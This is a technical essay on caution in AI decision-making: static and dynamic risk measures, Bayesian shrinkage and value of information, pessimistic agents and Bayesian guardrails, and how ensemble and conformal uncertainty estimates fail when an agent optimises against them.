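A *static* risk measure applies once, to the total return of a whole run. This can make an agent's plans inconsistent over time. According to *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011), a decision maker can consider Y riskier than Z in every situation that might arise tomorrow and still consider Z riskier today.

Gagne and Dayan give an example with α = 0.1. An agent takes an action that pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. In B it can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 otherwise.

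Before the agent starts, the worst 10 per cent of outcomes are exactly those in which it reaches B. If it plans to take the certain 0 there, its CVaR is 0. If it plans to gamble, its CVaR is the average of the gamble, 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so it plans to gamble. Once it is in B, however, the worst 10 per cent of the gamble is a loss of 2, so it abandons its plan and takes the 0, although it has learned only that it was unlucky enough to reach B.

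One solution is for the agent to commit to its original plan, which means changing α along the way. Here, α has to rise from 0.1 to 1 in state B. Caution then varies from state to state, but it depends on the agent's luck so far, not on how dangerous the state is. In a second example, an agent crosses a grid towards a goal worth 3, loses 2 if it quits, and loses 15 if it slips off the bottom edge. An agent that committed to its plan at α = 0.18 kept heading for the goal even in the row next to the edge. An agent starting in that row with the same α would have tried to quit.

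### Caution that compounds

The alternative is a *dynamic* risk measure, which applies the measure again at every step:

ρ(r₁ + ρ(r₂ + ρ(r₃ + …))).

*Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses this form for uncertainty about the model because the best policy then stays best as events unfold, and a Bellman equation can find it. 1R2R also uses a dynamic form. This suits offline learning because the policy has to stay near the data at every step.

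The disadvantage is that the caution compounds over successive steps. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that a loss of 5 follows only if four events, each with a probability of 10 per cent, happen in a row, which gives the loss a probability of one in 10,000. But at α = 0.1 the agent counts only the worst 10 per cent of outcomes at each step, so from the start it treats the loss as certain. It therefore accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid it.

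Mild settings can compound too. Suppose a run has 100 independent steps, each adding bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. With α = 0.9 at every step, the dynamic measure deducts 0.195 × 100 = 19.5. The standard deviation of the total is only 10, so a static measure would need an α of about 0.065 to deduct as much. With 1,000 steps, the equivalent static α is about one in a billion. Splitting the same task into four times as many steps at the same α doubles the deduction. This makes a dynamic α hard to interpret, which is why Rigter and colleagues evaluated their policies with a static measure.

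The entropic measure avoids the problem if rewards are undiscounted and each step uses the same κ. Applying it at every step then gives the same result as applying it once, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. The drawback is that κ depends on the scale of the rewards.

Benyamine and colleagues prove that very few risk measures could combine these advantages when the uncertainty is about the model. They consider measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes and never prefer a return that is always lower. If the true model is fixed but unknown, only the best case and the worst case satisfy Bellman equations in general. If a new model is drawn at every step, the ordinary average does too. Every measure with an intermediate level of caution, including CVaR and the entropic measure, needs another approach, such as adding the agent's history to the state,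 optimising the policy directly, or using a dynamic measure.

Researchers are still developing both static and dynamic risk measures. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) optimises static measures that combine CVaR at many levels, so the user chooses a set of weights instead of a single α. It reports better results than other risk-sensitive offline methods. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) uses dynamic measures.

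The theory also allows α to vary. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017) notes that the level at each step may depend on everything that has happened so far, but fixes it across time and states because the general problem is intractable. *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025) lets α change over time, but the algorithm takes the sequence of levels as given. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts with a policy someone has already chosen and constructs risk measures for each state under which the agent would never want to abandon that policy, so the levels of caution follow from the policy.

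## Does Bayesian decision theory make a caution parameter unnecessary?

Bayesian decision theory doesn't require the designer to pick a level of caution, as a risk measure such as CVaR does. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each way the world might be, and uses Bayes' rule to update it into a posterior as evidence arrives. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good or bad each outcome is. If the probabilities and utilities are right, no other rule does better on average. Any useful caution should already follow from them, so an extra deduction for caution can only make the agent's decisions worse.

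### Shrinking surprising estimates

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the tendency of a search to pick options whose value is overestimated, and proposed a Bayesian remedy. If three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average.

The effect is weaker when the options really differ. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. If they are three apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98 per cent of the time. The 0.54 is Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction of their original figure, 0.22, so the effect fades more slowly than they first reported. Many researchers still do not allow for it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven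 Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*. All but two estimated the benefits of a policy with a method that this effect is known to inflate.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before comparing the options. Suppose that the true values of actions follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ_p, and that an estimate V has an error with standard deviation σ_e. The posterior mean is

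wV + (1 − w)m, where w = σ_p²/(σ_p² + σ_e²).

A noisier estimate gives a posterior mean closer to the prior mean. In the worked example at the start, the familiar action had an estimated gain of 0.5 with an error of 0.1, and the novel one had an estimated gain of 1.5 with an error of 1.0. With m = 0 and σ_p = 0.5, their posterior means are 0.48 and 0.30, so the familiar action now ranks higher without anyone having to choose a κ.

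But the agent in that example took any action that scored above zero, so it would still take both. Shrinking a positive estimate towards zero never makes it negative. The agent refuses the novel action only if its prior says that untested actions are harmful on average, so that m is below zero. Rearranging the formula shows that the posterior mean is then positive exactly when

V − κσ_e² > 0, where κ = −m/σ_p².

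This is the usual rule for adaptive conservatism, with the variance of the error as the uncertainty score, and the prior determines κ. If κ is between 1.5 and 50, the agent takes the familiar action and rejects the unfamiliar one. With σ_p = 0.5, a prior mean of −0.5 gives κ = 2, so the agent takes only the familiar action. A prior mean of −0.25 gives κ = 1, so it takes both.

κ now measures something about the world, how harmful and how varied untested actions are, which is an advantage. A company that has run thousands of similar experiments can estimate m and σ_p from the pooled results. Even then, the choice of prior matters. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper on online experiments at Meta, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian results are sensitive to the prior, arguably most of all when the same experiments are used to pick the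 winners. They add a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce that sensitivity. Readers of an online essay, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, made the more basic objection that it is not obvious which prior to use. A prior fitted to ordinary actions is also weak evidence about an action unlike any of them.

Shrinkage can also correct an estimate without improving the decision. If every option has the same prior and the same error, shrinkage lowers the high estimates but doesn't change how the options rank, so the analyst is no longer disappointed but still picks the same option. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate estimate of the chosen option or the smallest loss from choosing badly.

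### Paying for information and keeping options open

A Bayesian agent can also postpone a decision to learn more. Suppose that an action gains G if it is safe and loses L if it is not, that the probability of a loss is p, and that doing nothing is worth zero. A test that reveals the truth before the agent acts is worth

min{pL, (1 − p)G}.

If the agent would have acted without the test, the test saves it the expected loss, pL. If it would have refrained, the test lets it collect the expected gain from the safe cases, (1 − p)G. With G = 1, p = 0.1 and L = 5, the test is worth 0.5. Raising L to 50 makes it worth 0.9. Keeping L at 5 and lowering p to 0.001 makes it worth 0.005. If asking a person reduces the payoff by 0.1, the agent asks in the first two cases and acts alone in the third. It therefore asks more when it is uncertain and the stakes are high, although nobody gave it a threshold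 for asking.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied similar reasoning to irreversible decisions in 1974. Suppose that damming a valley has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 3 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 4. The expected gain is 0.2, so a planner who compares building now with never building would build. If a year of study would settle the question, the planner could wait and build only if the study predicts a gain, for an expected gain of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than 1.6. If the planner could remove the dam at no cost, there would be much less reason to wait.

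Arrow and Fisher showed that this *option value* reduces the net benefit of developing land even for a planner who is indifferent to risk. Like risk aversion, it favors caution, but it requires no risk-aversion coefficient. The weight that Turner and colleagues derived for an impact penalty, κ = p/(1 − p), applies the same idea, with the chance of a correction in place of the year of study.

Both kinds of caution depend on the agent's own beliefs, so overconfidence removes them when the agent needs them. An agent that wrongly puts the chance of a loss at one in a billion sees almost no value in testing or waiting.

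### Why a Bayesian agent tries the unknown option

For a single bet, expected utility treats an unknown probability like a known one with the same average. Suppose one bet wins half the time, and another with the same payoffs wins with a probability that could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that can bet only once is indifferent between them. If it can bet repeatedly, it prefers the unknown one at first, because it can keep making that bet if it turns out well and switch to the other if it doesn't.

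Ni and colleagues demonstrate the effect in the paper that introduced NEUBAY. They use a *two-armed bandit*, in which an agent chooses between two slot machines, here 100 times. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the dataset contains only pulls of arm 0. An ensemble of reward models trained on these data disagreed roughly ten times as much on arm 1 as on arm 0.

An agent that subtracts κ times the ensemble's disagreement never tries arm 1 if κ is large enough. The Bayesian agent treats the ensemble as its posterior and maximises the average return over the models. It tries arm 1 briefly and then commits to the better arm. It earned slightly less than the cautious agent when arm 1 was worse and much more when arm 1 was better.

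An agent that always pulls arm 0 earns 50 on average. Suppose another agent can tell which arm is better after pulling arm 1 ten times. It earns 47 if arm 1 pays 20 per cent of the time and 80 if arm 1 pays 80 per cent of the time.

The agent loses little by experimenting only because it survives every pull. If each pull of arm 1 had a 5 per cent chance of destroying the machine, ten pulls would destroy it in about 40 per cent of runs. A Bayesian agent would account for this risk only if its models included it, and models trained on the payouts of arm 0 would not.

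Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if offline training gives an action almost no probability, the agent may find it hard to recover that action later, even when experience would show that it is good. Conservatism therefore has a drawback that tests of a fixed policy do not measure. The researchers also note that a policy that learns after deployment can still be risk-averse, but someone then has to choose how risk-averse, which brings back the caution parameter.

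### What replaced the penalty in NEUBAY

NEUBAY applies the bandit's logic to simulated robots. It picks one of its 100 networks at the start of each rollout and uses it throughout, whereas MOPO picks a new one at every step. The policy has a memory, so it can learn which network it is facing from what happens during the rollout, much as it would have to learn about the real environment. The uncertainty score only determines when a rollout stops.

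Ni and colleagues tested whether a penalty would help by subtracting κ times the score, after dividing the score by its average over the dataset. The table shows average scores on several sets of tasks. NeoRL uses the same kinds of robots as D4RL but with data from a narrower range of behaviour, and Adroit's tasks are for a robot hand. The last two columns leave out tasks with scores of about zero.

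| Setting | D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | NeoRL walking and running (9) | Adroit (3) | AntMaze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, cut-off at the highest score in the data | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| κ = 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| κ = 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| κ = 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| No penalty, cut-off at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

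On the D4RL robots, a small penalty made no difference and a large one hurt performance considerably, so on average the Bayesian agent did not need κ. Lowering the cut-off to the 90th percentile hurt performance on these robots far more than any of the penalties did.

A stricter cut-off makes the agent less cautious here because it shortens the rollouts. A rollout's estimated value is the sum of its predicted rewards plus γᴴ times a guess about everything after step H, and that guess tends to be too high. With γ = 0.99, the guess has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256, so the agent relies on it more when rollouts are short.

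The two settings that Ni and colleagues tuned for each dataset also affect how cautious the agent is. One is the share of real data in training, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. They describe a large share as a softened form of regularisation that keeps the agent from relying too much on the model. The other is the learning rate of the memory network. A low rate curbs overestimation by slowing learning.

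A penalty also helped a lot on some datasets, which the averages don't show. It raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on hopper-medium, which contains data from one mediocre policy. The score also rose from 24.5 to 48.2 on hopper data from random actions and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a pen-turning task with human demonstrations, but each of the three datasets needed a different κ.

If the 100 networks were a faithful posterior, adding a penalty shouldn't double the score. Ni and colleagues suggest that NEUBAY's weakness on narrow data may come from the limits of its posterior. If nearly all the networks wrongly predict that an unfamiliar movement works, averaging them does not reveal the mistake. In that case κ compensates for errors in the posterior, as it did for errors in MOPO's uncertainty score. Ni and colleagues also suggest bringing the penalty back where safety is critical.

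Other Bayesian methods put the caution into the prior. *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a policy already trained by an offline method such as CQL and uses it as a prior over actions. While acting, the agent updates its beliefs about the environment, draws possible plans from the prior policy, and averages them with weights proportional to exp(b × predicted return). At b = 0 it takes the plain average of the prior policy's suggestions. If two plans have predicted returns of 1 and 2, the better one gets 73 per cent of the weight at b = 1 and 99 per cent at b = 5. Jeong and colleagues report that this consistently improved the policies they started from. But the designer still sets b, and the prior still depends on the coefficient that made the original policy cautious.

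### Bayesian agents that keep a parameter

Cohen and Hutter built a parameter into a Bayesian agent on purpose. Their pessimistic agent, which ranks its models by probability and plans for the worst of those that together cover a share β of its belief, should never cause an event E for the first time. Their theorem states that the probability of success is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c_E is a constant that depends on the event.

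The proof uses a twin of the true model, like the one Cohen and colleagues later used to show how an imitator can fail. The twin predicts zero reward forever once E happens, and until then its probability stays at c_E times that of the true model. If β is high enough, the twin is among the models the agent considers, so any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or, if every plan has a worst case of zero, asks its mentor.

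The twin would not stop an agent that maximised expected utility from causing E. Suppose c_E is 0.001, leaving E alone is worth 0.80, and causing E is worth 0.81 in the true model and nothing in the twin. If these are the only two models, the expected value of causing E is about 0.809, so this agent causes E, while the pessimistic agent refuses.

The β needed for this protection depends on w and c_E, which nobody knows. If w is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, then β has to be at least 0.9999999 for a 99 per cent guarantee, and at β = 0.95 the theorem guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could start after a long period under the mentor's control, which would raise the probability of the true model. But even if w came close to 1, β would still have to be about 0.99999, because data gathered before E happens cannot change c_E.

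*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to checking individual actions. Its *guardrail* keeps theories by the same rule as the pessimistic imitator, so a smaller α keeps more of them. The guardrail estimates an action's risk as the highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts, and rejects the action if this estimate exceeds a threshold C. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk.

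Suppose that three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.6. An ordinary Bayesian would use the average, 0.017. With α = 0.01, the guardrail keeps all three theories and its estimate is 0.6. With α = 0.05, it drops the third and the estimate falls to 0.05. With α = 0.5, it keeps only the first and the estimate is 0.001. A large α therefore makes the guardrail less cautious than simple averaging.

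Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a ten-armed bandit that explodes if a reward is too high, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off. A hidden pattern has the same ten features, and an arm's average reward is the number of features that are on in both. The agent starts out considering all 1,024 possible patterns equally likely and has up to 25 pulls to learn which is right. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each setting.

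With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse, so the extra parameter did not clearly improve on the average in this test.

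The theorem gives little help in choosing α. The prior probability of the true pattern is 1/1,024, so for δ = 0.01, α has to be below about 0.00001, where the guardrail rejects nearly everything. For larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but that average is misleading because a large α usually led to an underestimate for actions with a true risk of 50 per cent.

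The threshold C was a separate problem. Bengio and colleagues tested a guardrail that was given the true risk of every action, and it still allowed many explosions at C = 0.1. If every pull has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is 93 per cent. An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need a fixed threshold, because it acts whenever the risk is below G/(G + L), where G is the gain and L is the loss. With a gain of 1, that limit is 17 per cent when the loss is 5 and about one in 100,000 when the loss is 100,000, whereas a fixed C doesn't change with the loss.

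### Is it rational to avoid unknown probabilities?

Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture. People who prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins cannot be maximising expected utility, because they would have to think that red and black each have less than a 50 per cent chance in the second urn, and the two chances must add up to 100 per cent.

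Economists have developed theories in which this preference, *ambiguity aversion*, is rational. In the theory of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), a decision-maker holds a set of priors instead of one, and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the set allows the share of red balls to be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, a bet that pays 1 on either colour is worth 0.3, while the same bet on the first urn is worth 0.5. The size of the set has the same role as κ. Cohen and Hutter's agent works in the same way, except that β and the posterior determine which models are in the set.

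Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) proposed a rule that takes every model into account instead of only the worst case. The decision-maker calculates an option's expected utility under each model, applies a curved function that gives extra weight to low values, and averages the results over the models. The curvature measures aversion to ambiguity and is separate from the decision-maker's beliefs. If the function is a straight line, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility.

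The gamble with unknown odds from the discussion of risk measures has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −0.5, so its average is 0.7. Under the exponential utility function −exp(−ax), it is worth the same as a sure gain of 0.47 when a = 1 and 0.21 when a = 2. An agent offered a sure gain of 0.4 instead takes the gamble only if a is below about 1.27, and Bayesian decision theory does not determine a.

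Bayesian critics consider this behaviour irrational. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that it leads people to avoid free information and to be swayed by sunk costs. They think the choices people make in Ellsberg's experiment come from a habit of suspecting that someone has rigged the odds, which is useful in everyday life but out of place in an experiment.

A simple bet shows the aversion to information. Suppose that an agent with the 30-to-70 set of priors will win 1 if a fair coin lands heads, so the bet is worth 0.5. After the flip, someone draws a ball from the second urn and offers to tell the agent only whether the coin and ball match, with heads matching red and tails matching black. If they match, the probability of heads equals the share of red balls, and if they don't, it equals the share of black balls. Either share could be as low as 30 per cent, so either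 answer lowers the value of the bet to 0.3, and the agent would pay up to 0.2 not to hear it. An expected-utility agent would never pay to avoid free information. This matters for AI design because developers want a cautious agent to ask questions and listen to the answers.

Defenders of using a set of priors reply that the Bayesian alternative is also flawed. Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler argued in 2009 that, without enough information to justify a prior, it is more rational to admit this than to act on an arbitrary number. The two sides disagree about whether it is worse to use a set of priors and risk inconsistent behavior over time, or to use a single prior and risk being consistently wrong about something the agent has no evidence on.

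### One in a million or one in ten thousand

An expected-utility agent has no caution parameter κ, so its caution depends on its probabilities and utilities. Suppose an action gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 100,000 in a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is one in a million, the expected loss is 0.1 and the agent acts. If it is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is 10 and the agent refrains. The decision changes at a probability of about one in 100,000.

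Evidence is unlikely to settle which estimate of the catastrophe rate is right. Two designers can watch the same n trials, see no catastrophe, and still reach different estimates. Designer A initially treats every catastrophe rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and ends with an estimate of 1/(n + 2). Designer B initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the catastrophe is impossible, and otherwise agrees with A. B's estimate is about 1/(n + 2)².

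| Clean trials | A's estimate | A's decision | B's estimate | B's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 102 | Refrain | About 1 in 10,000 | Refrain |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | Refrain | About 1 in 1 million | Act |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | Refrain | About 1 in 100 million | Act |

B acts after 1,000 clean trials, while A still refuses after 10,000 and would need about 100,000 to act. If the trials risk a catastrophe, nobody will ever run that many. Neither prior is absurd, and the choice between them determines whether the agent acts, much as a choice of κ would.

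The utility has the same effect. At a probability of one in ten thousand, an agent acts if its designer sets the loss at 5,000 and refrains if the designer sets it at 100,000. In this decision only the product of the probability and the loss matters, just as only the product of κ and u matters in a penalty. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the agent's behaviour almost unchanged, so a designer who finds the agent too bold cannot tell from its behaviour which number is wrong.

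Even so, the Bayesian form is easier to check than κ. The loss from a given catastrophe is the same whichever action causes it, so a designer can set the loss once and use it across tasks, and it doesn't change when someone adds networks to an ensemble. Common risks also leave records. If an agent estimates that certain actions fail 10 per cent of the time, a few hundred cases are enough to check the estimate, and with accurate probabilities no κ is needed. A catastrophe that has never happened has no such records, so the agent's caution depends on the prior.

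## How do uncertainty estimates fail when an agent optimises against them?

Priors, kernels and ensembles all estimate how wrong an agent may be, and caution that adapts to uncertainty is only as good as that estimate. The estimate has to meet a higher standard than an ordinary forecast, because the agent searches for the action that scores best after the penalty for uncertainty is subtracted. It can fail because all the models behind it share a mistake, or because it is right on average but wrong in particular cases. It can also fail through selection, where even rare errors matter a lot because the search favours actions whose uncertainty the estimate understates.

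### A blind spot that no coefficient removes

Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 options that are all truly worth 0. The error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 1 for 999 options and 5 for the other, the blind spot. The uncertainty score u is 1 for every option, so it is correct for the 999 but only a fifth of what it should be for the blind spot.

The highest of the 999 ordinary estimates averages about 3.2. The blind spot's estimate exceeds the highest ordinary one about 26 per cent of the time, and averages about 6.3 when it does. The agent ranks options by estimate minus κ × u. Every option has u = 1, so each is lowered by κ, and the agent picks the blind spot about 26 per cent of the time whether κ is 0, 2 or 200. If the blind spot's u had been 5, κ = 2 would have subtracted 10 from its estimate and 2 from each ordinary one, and the agent would have picked it only about 1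 per cent of the time.

Letting the agent do nothing, at a value of 0, makes κ relevant again, but in an unhelpful way.

| κ | How often the agent acts | Share of those actions that are the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Practically always | 26% |
| 3 | 81% | 32% |
| 4 | 24% | 89% |
| 5 | 16% | Over 99% |

Raising κ makes the agent act less often, but it removes the correctly scored options first. At κ = 5, when the agent does act, it almost always picks the one incorrectly scored option.

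Searching more widely has a similar effect. If one option in 1,000 is a blind spot and the agent searches 10,000 options, it picks one of the ten blind spots about 92 per cent of the time.

Without the blind spot, selection would be a milder problem. The winner's estimate would still be about 3.2 too high, far outside the usual 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 1.96, even though 95 per cent of the 1,000 intervals contain the true value. But κ = 4 would stop all but about 3 per cent of the mistakes. A global coefficient can correct for the size of the search and for a score that is too low by the same factor everywhere, but not for an error that affects only some options.

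### Mistakes that every model shares

An ensemble underestimates its error when its members make the same mistake. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.2. The members' spread reflects only the individual part, so the uncertainty estimate is about 0.2 when the real error is about 1. Adding members makes the estimate more precise but no closer to 1. Multiplying κ by five would fix the problem if the ratio of shared to individual error were the same for every action, but there is no reason to expect this.

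Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same answer 42 per cent of the time on one leaderboard and 60 per cent on another. These rates are at least about double what the baselines would predict, and the more accurate models agreed more. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed on its questions picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. An uncertainty score based on disagreement among these models would often have been low on questions that most of them got wrong.

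Ensemble members can also agree because they are all equally ignorant. In an example from *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, every training record comes from one setting, where the outcomes are coin flips. In an untried setting, a hidden fact decides the outcome, and the records contain no information about it. Well-trained networks all learn to predict 50 per cent there, so their disagreement is zero. In a slightly noisier version, the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, but the measured disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. A disagreement score would treat the ignorance as ordinary chance, and an agent that penalised only epistemic uncertainty would ignore it. Checking calibration wouldn't reveal the problem, because a forecast of 50 per cent is accurate on average.

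A related failure occurs when the models are too simple for the data. If the true relationship is a curve and every model in an ensemble can only fit a straight line, they all fit nearly the same line, and the gap between the line and the curve looks like noise. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) shows this on artificial data with almost no noise, where a deep ensemble (networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their data) overstated aleatoric uncertainty and understated epistemic uncertainty.

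There is also evidence in favour of using such scores. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) claims that prediction errors outside the data are typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) makes a similar claim, assuming the model has enough capacity. But a highly correlated score can still have the blind spot, because even if it is right about 999 options in 1,000, a strong optimiser can find the one it gets wrong.

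### When pessimism turns into a bonus

An ensemble can also mislead because of how its members learn. In *Q-ensembles*, several networks each estimate Q(s,a), and the agent uses their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Many algorithms train every network on the same pessimistic Bellman target, computed from the whole ensemble. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that sharing a target this way can raise the estimates instead of lowering them.

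The cause is the way networks generalise. When a network lowers its estimate in one place, its estimate elsewhere may rise, much as pushing down one end of a seesaw lifts the other. Suppose the penalty for state A is 1 and the penalty for state B is 0.2. Suppose also that B's value depends on A's with a weight of −0.5 and that γ = 0.9. With a shared target, the penalty for A is passed on to B, so B's total penalty is

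0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.5) × 1 = −0.25,

which is a bonus of 0.25.

With independent targets, each network learns from its own estimates, and the agent measures the spread only at the end. If the networks' deviations at A and B are independent, the standard deviation at B is √(0.2² + 0.45²), or about 0.49. A standard deviation can't be negative, so the result is always a penalty. Ghasemipour et al. derived the general form of this argument for infinitely wide networks. The shared target produced at least one bonus in 221 of 1,000 simulated runs with small random problems.

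On the two hardest AntMaze datasets, 64 networks with independent targets scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for implicit Q-learning. Shared targets failed completely on the ant mazes with either 4 or 64 networks, although the code differed from the independent version by only two lines. Ensembles whose members share most of a network need less computation, but they also failed there with most settings.

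Making the ensemble members independent did not remove the need for the coefficient κ. The reported values were 4 for six of the nine maze tasks and 8 for the other three, and most tasks also needed a second penalty, with its own weight, to keep the agent near the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found the second penalty necessary when the data contained only expert behaviour, since an ensemble trained without bad actions has little basis for predicting their results.

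### Average coverage and local coverage

Calibration seems to avoid these problems, because conformal prediction guarantees coverage however poor the underlying score is. The standard proof relies on ranks. If a new error is drawn from the same source as 99 held-out errors, it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it exceeds the 95th smallest held-out error at most 5 per cent of the time.

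However, the 5 per cent is an average over all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The doctor's intervals could be right for 95 per cent of patients but wrong for every patient under 25, if that group makes up no more than 5 per cent of the total. Such intervals have 95 per cent *marginal* coverage, but patients would prefer *conditional* coverage, which means 95 per cent for people with their own age, history and symptoms.

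Earlier work had shown that a method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution only if its intervals have infinite average length at almost every point, because a finite sample cannot rule out a sudden jump in the outcome at a value it does not contain. Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could offer a weaker guarantee, with coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, that means 95 per cent coverage in every group containing at least a tenth of patients.

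There is a crude way to get this. If the intervals are wrong for only 0.5 per cent of all patients, then even if all the errors fall in one group containing 10 per cent of patients, only 5 per cent of that group get a wrong interval. In general, marginal coverage of 1 − αδ is enough. Their theorem states that no distribution-free method can do essentially better. If L(p) is the shortest average length that achieves coverage p under the true distribution, the average interval must be at least as long as the smallest value, for c between 0 and 1, of

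(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

At c = 1, this is the length of the crude solution. Smaller values of c correspond to sometimes returning an empty interval at random, which is no more informative.

If errors follow a bell curve and their tails are known, the interval seems to widen only modestly, from 1.96 standard deviations either side to 2.81 when δ is 0.1 and about 4.06 when δ is 0.001. Without that knowledge, the crude method has to rely on ranks alone, and to get a finite interval it needs at least 199 held-out records when δ is 0.1 and 19,999 when δ is 0.001.

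As an agent optimises, it concentrates on fewer actions, so the group that matters becomes a smaller share, δ, of the calibration data. The blind spot in the example is 0.1 per cent of the options, so an interval with 95 per cent marginal coverage could be wrong for every option in it and use only 0.1 of the 5 percentage points of error allowed.

Local guarantees are possible if someone names the groups beforehand or makes an assumption about the data. A designer can, for example, split patients by age and calibrate each group separately. Barber and colleagues extend the method to richer collections of groups, such as all sets of patients within some distance of a given patient. This works well when the collection is simple relative to the amount of data, but gives no improvement when it is too complex. With 4,000 features per case and fewer than 2,000 records, a guarantee for every such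 neighbourhood is no better than the crude solution. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes later relaxations, including one that assumes a particular form for the distribution of the scores.

### Why calibration lapses when the policy changes

The rank argument also requires the new case to come from the same source as the held-out ones. An agent that uses the intervals to choose its actions breaks this condition. When a developer calibrates on data from an old policy, the new policy takes actions with high lower bounds, which are disproportionately the actions whose errors the intervals understate. Recalibrating on the new policy's data changes the bounds, which changes the policy again. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a circular dependence. Dividing the states into regions and calibrating each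 one does not fully solve the problem, because a new policy can visit different states within the same region, as *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) points out.

One repair is to widen the safety margin in proportion to the size of each policy update. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) assumes that a policy change of size D can raise the prediction error by at most b × D, and adds that amount to the margin. If the old margin is 0.5 metres, b is 2 and D is 0.1, the new margin is 0.7 metres. The guarantee then survives the update provided that b is large enough, so the designer has to choose b instead of choosing the margin directly.

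Another fix is to reweight the old data. Suppose the old policy took a certain action in 10 of 1,000 held-out records and the new policy always takes it. Each of those 10 records gets a weight of 100 and the others get 0, so only 10 records count towards the calibration. A 95 per cent interval needs at least 19, so the method returns an infinitely wide one. If the old policy never took the action, reweighting is impossible. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the weights are also hard to calculate in high-dimensional spaces, which has limited practical use.

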